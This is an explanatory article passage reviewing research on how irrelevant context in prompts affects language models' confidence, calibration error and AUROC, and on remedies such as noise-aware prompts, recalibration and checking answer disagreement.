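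Varying the task may help more than varying the model. One prompt could ask for the irrelevant sentences and another for the facts the solution needs. Any sentence that appears in both lists, or in neither, would be worth rechecking. An answer from the original prompt could also count as one of the votes, since that prompt still contains any facts lost in rewriting.

If a mistake appears in every rewrite, only information from outside the process can reveal it. A user could test the whole process on questions with known answers and measure how often it is right at each level of confidence. In the invented example, answers with a confidence of 0.85 would prove right 10% of the time and those with 0.88 half the time, and the user could correct the figures accordingly. If confidence were 0.95 after every rewrite, such a correction could at most replace 0.95 with 0.82 for every answer. The average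 confidence would then be right, but the user still couldn't tell which rewrites had lost a fact.

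## What studies of confidence under irrelevant context have measured

A full test of a remedy would measure a model's accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC on the same questions without a distractor, with one, and with both the distractor and the remedy.

No published study appears to have done all of this. The closest ones compare two of the three conditions, mix several kinds of distractor together, or measure something close to confidence rather than confidence itself. Their results conflict on whether irrelevant text makes a model more or less confident.

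### Does irrelevant text raise or lower confidence?

The closest study is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*. They asked models for an answer and a confidence percentage, and supplied passages like those a search engine might return. The clean prompt contained one passage supporting the right answer. The distracted prompts added two passages written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were irrelevant to the question, related to it without answering it, or in support of a wrong answer. A passage that supports a wrong answer is false evidence, so only the first two kinds count as distractor context.

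The reported comparison used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size. They answered 800 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 150 from Bamboogle, where each answer requires combining facts. Adding two irrelevant passages to the useful one raised both models' average confidence. ECE rose moderately, and AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model, which means confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding related passages had similar effects, with AUROC falling by 4.6% and 10.7%, respectively.

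It isn't clear whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points, because Liu and colleagues use both elsewhere. An 8.6% fall from an AUROC of 0.70 would leave 0.64 if the change is relative and 0.61 if it is in points. Irrelevant passages may also have lowered AUROC more than related ones only by chance. The stated margins of error are ±0.035 for 800 questions and ±0.08 for 150. Both equal 0.98/√n, the usual worst-case formula for a percentage, which may understate the uncertainty in an AUROC.

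With passages from ordinary search tools, average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58 for the four models tested. The highest figure was 0.76, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Bamboogle. If that came entirely from overconfidence, the model was right on at most 24% of the questions. There is no clean condition to compare these figures with, so we can't tell how much of the error came from irrelevant passages and how much from questions that were too hard.

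Agreement among sampled answers can also rise when the added text is useless. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B on about 3,000 questions from each of three collections. They drew ten answers per question and calculated seven measures of uncertainty. One, EigV, approximates the number of different meanings among the ten answers, so a value of 1 means all ten agree. The table shows the average EigV with no document, with a randomly chosen document, and with a document that contains the answer.

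| Model and questions | No document | Random document | Useful document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-chat, Natural Questions | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.21 |
| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, a random document made Mistral's answers agree with each other as much as a useful document did. Random documents did not improve accuracy, so anyone who measured confidence by that agreement would have trusted the answers more without good reason.

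Some of the effect probably comes from the prompts. The prompt without a document was just a request for an answer, while the one with a document also limited the answer to ten tokens and required it to come from either the document or the model's memory. Shorter answers have fewer ways to differ, so the limit alone could have made the samples agree more. Mistral may also have often replied that the document didn't contain the answer, in which case all ten samples would agree on a wrong answer. A control with the longer instruction and no document would have separated these effects from that of the document.

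The rise in agreement came from the questions where the answer changed. When Llama2-chat gave the same answer with and without the random document, its EigV rose from 2.21 to 2.45 on Natural Questions and from 1.76 to 1.87 on TriviaQA, and hardly moved on PopQA. Since the overall averages fell, the samples must have become much more uniform where the document (or the new prompt) changed the answer. The model becomes less sure when its answer stays the same and surer when it changes, which is roughly the failure that matters most to someone relying on its confidence.

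On TriviaQA, however, adding the random document raised predictive entropy, which is based on the probabilities of the sampled answers, for both models. It rose from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. AUROC usually fell when the prompt included documents, except when Soudani and colleagues supplied the useful one.

Lee and colleagues also found that entropy rose as they added distractors, but part of the rise could come from how they scored it. Their score uses only the ten highest token entropies in each response. They also found that models write longer reasoning when distractors resemble the question, and a longer response has more chances to contain ten very uncertain tokens. The score could therefore rise even if the typical token were no less certain.

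#### A shift that can be written as a formula

The most precise description of how irrelevant text changes probabilities comes from models that answer questions about images. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about a picture, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For each question they calculated a margin:

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

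A margin of zero is an even split. They found that the margin with the passage, m꜀, was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, m₀:

m꜀ ≈ a × m₀ + b

POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on this test, the fitted line had a slope (a) of 0.55 and an intercept (b) of −1.05, and it accounted for 90% of the variation. The passage roughly halved the margins and then shifted them toward "no."

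Suppose the model's clean probability of "yes" is 88%, a margin of 2. Adding the irrelevant passage lowers the margin to 0.05 and the probability to 51%, while a "no" that starts at 88% rises to 90%. By this formula, the answer stays "yes" only if its clean probability was above about 87%. An answer that flips to "no" has a probability of at most 74%, because the clean margin was positive and the new margin can't be lower than −1.05. Distractors of this kind therefore produce more low-confidence errors than confident ones.

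That is very different from Lucy's 66 dollars, because the image models answered in one word, without written reasoning that could obscure their uncertainty. The presence of written reasoning, the thing researchers measure as confidence, and the distractor's resemblance to evidence probably all affect whether confidence rises or falls.

#### Changes that averages hide

Irrelevant text can change many of a newer model's individual answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before questions from four difficult tests. They sampled 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any test. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the science test GPQA, but by 53 points, after correction for sampling noise,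 on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The pseudo-words raised its accuracy on other questions.

These changes matter for calibration because the calibration gap compares two averages. Suppose a user's confidence in each answer equals the model's true chance of being right on the clean prompt, and the distractor changes that chance by Δ. The expected Brier score for an answer whose new chance of being right is p is then

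p × (1 − p) + Δ²

The gap depends only on the average of Δ, which can be zero when gains and losses cancel, but the Δ² terms in the Brier score can only add up. If confidence didn't follow the changes in accuracy, a 53-point fall on a tenth of the questions would add about 0.03 to Mistral Large 3's average Brier score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether confidence follows those changes.

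Irrelevant context changed results more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong with the clean prompt. The correlation between this uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.21 when the two were measured on separate samples. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether the change helped or hurt.

### The nearest test of a remedy

Liu and colleagues tested one prompt that resembles the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and they measured confidence with it. Their "noise-aware" prompt gives the model three rules:

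- If passages contradict each other, answer from your own knowledge.
- If a passage is irrelevant, ignore it, so that the answer and the confidence are the same as they would be without it.
- If no passage helps, answer from your own knowledge.

The second rule describes what a perfect remedy for distractor context would do. The prompt also has the model judge each passage before answering, so it is more elaborate than the one-sentence instruction that Shi and colleagues used.

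The table compares this prompt with a plain request for an answer and a confidence. It also includes models that Liu and colleagues trained to follow the rules. Each figure is an average over four sets of questions, with three passages per question.

| Model | ECE: plain | ECE: prompt | ECE: trained | AUROC: plain | AUROC: prompt | AUROC: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
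| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

The prompt lowered ECE for every model, and in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, which is too consistent to be chance. But it also lowered AUROC for three of the four models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54 on three of the four question sets, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

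An invented example shows how a prompt can improve ECE while making AUROC worse. A model gives 50 right answers at 95% confidence and 50 wrong ones at 85%. ECE is poor, at 0.45, but AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Then a prompt makes the model more cautious, and it gives all 100 answers at 70%. ECE falls to 0.20 and the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.29, but AUROC falls to 0.5. A reader who had learned to distrust anything below 90% could tell right answers from wrong ones with the original prompt, but not with the new one.

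Llama-3.1-8B did better, improving on both measures. With five passages per question, as with three, ECE fell for all four models, and AUROC rose for Llama and fell for the others. With passages from a real search tool, ECE again fell for all four, though by only about 0.02 for the two DeepSeek models, and AUROC rose for two models and fell for two. Whether the prompt helps readers tell which answers to doubt seems to depend heavily on the model.

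These results don't show how much of the harm to calibration from irrelevant passages the prompt undid. Some passages in this test were false, and some questions came with no useful passage. The rule about contradictions could account for much of the fall in ECE, because a model that falls back on its own knowledge should be less confident. The test also had no condition with the same questions and only the useful passage, so we can't tell how much of the remaining ECE of 0.31 to 0.39 the distractors caused. To test the second rule alone, researchers would need to run the prompt on the clean and irrelevant-passage conditions from the first experiment.

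### Why answer options don't settle the question

Chhikara's study of answer options reports calibration under clean and "distracted" conditions, so it appears to be the missing evidence. GPT-4o's ECE fell sharply when the questions came with options, and a reader could conclude from this that distractors improve calibration.

The options seem to have reduced calibration error mostly by raising accuracy, and may have hardly changed confidence. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. With the options, accuracy was 73% and ECE 0.037, so mean confidence was between about 69% and 77%. Without them, accuracy was 35% and ECE 0.450, so mean confidence was at most 80%, and close to 80% if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

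Adding answer options raised accuracy and closed the gap between accuracy and confidence, but distractor context lowers accuracy. If confidence is just as slow to adjust to distractor context, an irrelevant sentence will open a gap. This is only an inference from a different task.

The options also help a model catch its mistakes, because they include the right answer. If Lucy's problem came with the options 61, 66, 76 and 80, a model that had calculated 70 could rule that out and try again.

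Wrong options could still help check confidence. A user could ask the model separately how likely it is that Lucy has 76 dollars and how likely it is that she has 66. If the model gave 90% to both, at least one figure would be too high, since the two answers can't both be right. This would detect excess confidence without anyone knowing the right answer, but it would miss a model that consistently gave 66 a high probability and 76 a low one.

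### Asking the model to doubt its answer

Some prompts are designed to improve the model's stated confidence without addressing the distractor. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) describes several. In one, the model states its confidence in each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure. In another, the model is shown the finished answer in a separate chat session and asked how likely it is to be correct. The rationale for the separate session is that the model may judge an answer better when it is no longer producing it.

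Liu and colleagues tested a related method on their mixture of passages. The method asks the model whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. It did worse than the plain request, with higher ECE for three of the four models and lower AUROC for all four. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.434, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

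Asking the model three times and averaging the confidence attached to the most common answer lowered average ECE from 0.411 to 0.352 for Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed it for two other models, and raised it from 0.437 to 0.462 for a fourth. The three attempts probably repeat many of the same mistakes because the prompt contains the same passages each time.

Research on models' internals suggests why asking a model to doubt its answer may not work well. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence to a small set of internal components. When the researchers substituted a different answer, these components responded to whatever answer the model was committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Intervening on ten of them greatly improved calibration. If a model's stated confidence mostly reflects having an answer at all, the model would give about the same percentage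 for Lucy's 66 dollars as for 76.

Asking a model to doubt its answer might work better if the prompt included the likely cause of error, for instance by asking whether the answer would change if one sentence were deleted. None of these studies tested such a prompt.

### Recalibrating on distracted data

A user can also correct confidence after the model has answered, with a formula fitted to its results on questions with known answers.

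How well a confidence correction works depends on the prompts used to fit it. Suppose a model always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time on clean prompts and 70% of the time on distracted ones. A correction fitted on distracted prompts would make it underconfident by 20 points on clean ones. If half the prompts contain a distractor and the user fits one correction to all of them, every answer gets 0.8. Average confidence then matches overall accuracy, but the model is 10 points overconfident on distracted prompts and 10 points underconfident on clean ones. A better correction would have to take into account which prompts contain a distractor.

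Wang and colleagues provide the nearest measured example. They estimated a and b for LLaVA-1.5-7B from pairs of clean and distracted prompts, and then reversed the shift on new questions:

corrected margin = (m꜀ − b) / a

The passages in this test came after a line suggesting they might be related to the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on four image tests.

| Test | Clean | Distracted | Corrected | Share of loss restored |
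| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 81% |
| AMBER | 82.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 62% |
| MME | 78.7 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78% |
| GQA | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 78% |

Values of a and b estimated on POPE recovered 62% to 79% of the loss on the other three tests, so the shift is partly a property of the model and not just of one set of questions. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered a smaller share on GSM-IC, though the tasks have little in common. The distraction in this test was also unusually strong, changing 16.6% of the answers on POPE, compared with 2.3% in the main experiment with the same model.

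This study includes all three conditions but measures only accuracy and changed answers, not calibration. The share of POPE answers that differed from the clean answer fell from 16.6% to 6.1%, so the corrected margins should be closer to the clean ones. At best, that would restore the model's clean confidence, including any overconfidence.

The correction distorts the model's confidence when applied to a prompt that doesn't need it. With the POPE values given earlier, a clean prompt on which the model is evenly split would get a corrected margin of 1.91, or an 87% probability of "yes." The method also needs a fixed pair of answers and a distractor that pushes the model in a consistent direction. An irrelevant number in a word problem can lead to many different wrong answers, so there is no single margin to correct.

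Most corrections adjust the confidence without changing the answer. If a correction always turns a higher raw confidence into a higher corrected one, it can't change AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't study distractors, but it shows a confidence signal breaking down on harder medical questions. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.781 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. On 500 specialist questions with up to ten options, the model answered only 14.8% correctly and the AUROC fell to 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. More elaborate corrections, which accounted for each question's similarity to the easier ones, raised this to 0.507 at best.

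Other measures of confidence were no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.522, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and a stated rating from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.391. Stated ratings from newer and much larger models also performed poorly on the specialist questions. Their AUROC was 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, down from 0.869 on the licensing questions, and 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

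Irrelevant passages don't usually make a model's confidence completely uninformative. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, they lowered AUROC, but confidence still partly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. To train the models, the researchers generated 16 responses to each training question and kept those that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules. From these they chose the response whose confidence best matched whether its answer was correct. Of 96,000 responses from each model, 1,945 remained for training. After training, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than with the prompt alone for all four models, and AUROC was higher than with either the prompt or the plain request. Correcting the confidence scores afterwards could not have raised AUROC.

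Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning was much less effective, and it left both DeepSeek models with worse ECE than the plain request did. The written judgments of the passages therefore seem to matter, though longer training examples could also help for other reasons. Training reduced the problem, but even the best results left confidence wrong by 26 to 34 points on average. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

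### Lowering confidence when answers disagree

When a model's answer changes with the context, that is some sign of uncertainty. A user could run each question with both the original prompt and a rewritten one that removes some of the context, and lower the confidence whenever the two answers differ. This method needs no access to token probabilities, and it directly tests whether the removed text changed the answer.

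Soudani and colleagues tested a correction that includes this idea, using answers with and without a retrieved document instead of a rewritten one. They multiply the model's uncertainty by

k₄ − (k₁ × E + k₂ × R₁ + k₃ × R₂)

E measures how closely the two answers agree. R₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. Both R scores range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the four constants by trying many combinations on 300 questions from each collection. When a trained fact-checking model supplied the R scores, the best values were 0.05 for k₁ and k₂, 0.90 for k₃ and 1.20 for k₄.

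With Llama2-chat, the correction raised AUROC for all four uncertainty measures on all three question datasets, by 0.027 to 0.098. The largest gain was for EigV on PopQA, from 0.624 to 0.722. These uncertainty scores aren't probabilities, so the gains show better discrimination, not whether ECE improved, although the paper calls them calibration.

Very little of the gain can have come from agreement between the two answers. If the document supports neither answer, the multiplier is 1.15 when they agree and 1.20 when they don't, a difference of about 4%. If the document supports both and they agree, it is 0.20. The multiplier depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer. Soudani and colleagues also found that giving more weight to the other two terms lowered AUROC.

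The method treats support from the document as a sign that an answer is right, so it assumes that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. The researchers didn't test the correction on the random documents, because search tools usually return something relevant. If a model correctly remembers an answer and the document is about something else, the correction needlessly raises the model's uncertainty. A misleading passage that seems to support a wrong answer would lower the uncertainty.

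In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant context changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's, with little effect on overall accuracy. Since accuracy barely changed, about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. A changed answer is a reason to trust the model less on that question, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two answers.

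A user also can't rely on another model to find the fragile questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found an average correlation of zero between different models' changes on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Within GPT-5.4, they found a correlation of 0.37 between the changes caused by different types of irrelevant text. Some questions therefore tend to be fragile for a particular model across distractors, and a user might find them by trying several irrelevant texts.

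When the original and rewritten prompts lead to different answers, how much to reduce the model's confidence depends on how good the rewrites are. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both prompts lead to the same right answer on 65 and the same wrong answer on 10. Rewriting corrects a wrong answer on 20 more and spoils a right one on the last 5. The rewritten prompt's answers are then right 87% of the time when the two agree (65 of 75) and 80% when they disagree (20 of 25), so halving the confidence after every disagreement would make the model badly underconfident. But if rewriting corrected 10 answers and spoiled 15, its answers would be right only 40% of the time after a disagreement, and halving would be about right. A user would have to measure how often rewriting corrects and spoils answers, using questions with known answers and the kind of distractor the model will encounter in use.
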